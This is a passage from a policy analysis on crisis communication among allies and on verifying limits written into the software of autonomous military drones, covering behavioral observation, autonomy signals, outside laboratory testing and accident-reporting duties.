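The allies could agree in advance on who would tell A what. The country under attack would make the first call, because its officers know what is happening on the ground. NATO's military headquarters would tell A which allied aircraft were in the air and that they had no orders to strike A's territory. Only the council would say whether the alliance regarded the event as an armed attack. The country under attack would keep its right of self-defense, so the allies would also need its promise to consult them before firing beyond its own airspace. Otherwise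 one government could break a pause that the other 31 had announced.

If an ally's swarm attacks by accident, a rival may assume that Washington approved the attack. The United States should therefore be ready to say within minutes that the drones are not American and that it has asked their owner to recall them.

### Checking rules written in software

Many of the proposed limits exist only in code. B can photograph a drone's missiles, but not the code that controls when it fires them. Even if A let B's inspectors read the code, A could replace it the next day. Shugart lists related facts that a rival cannot readily check, such as whether a person is steering the drone and how many drones are in the area.

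Horowitz and Scharre suggest judging autonomous craft by their behavior instead, but this takes many observations. If A's drones broke a separation rule in 1 percent of encounters, B would need 299 encounters to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. At 30 encounters a year, that would take B ten years alone, but only one year if it pooled results with nine other countries that each recorded as many. This is a practical reason to bring in allies, provided that A does not update its software during the year.

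Even then, good behavior in peacetime says little about what the drones will do once A has loaded its wartime settings.

State A could mark its drones with lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. Horowitz and Scharre doubt that rivals would believe such signals unless states had strong reasons to be truthful. "Level of autonomy" is also vague, and even operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own systems would do. If State B trusted a signal but misread it, that could be more dangerous than having no signal at all.

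An outside laboratory could test A's software without giving it to B. It would run the software through an agreed set of simulated situations, such as a lost radio link near a border, and report only whether the drones turned back. Shugart writes that China prefers multilateral verification to bilateral, so it might find this arrangement easier to accept than American inspectors. But the laboratory could not prove that A had loaded the same software into every drone, and a spy working there could learn how to defeat the drones.

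A duty to report accidents is much easier to check than a rule about human control, because no outsider can see whether an officer really considered a strike before approving it. By contrast, if A's drones stray into B's airspace, B's radar records when they crossed the border, and its duty officer's log shows when A called. B would still have to allow for cases in which A did not know its drones had strayed, because a hijacker can leave A's screens looking normal. And if a drone goes astray over open sea and nobody else detects it, A can fail to report it without being caught.
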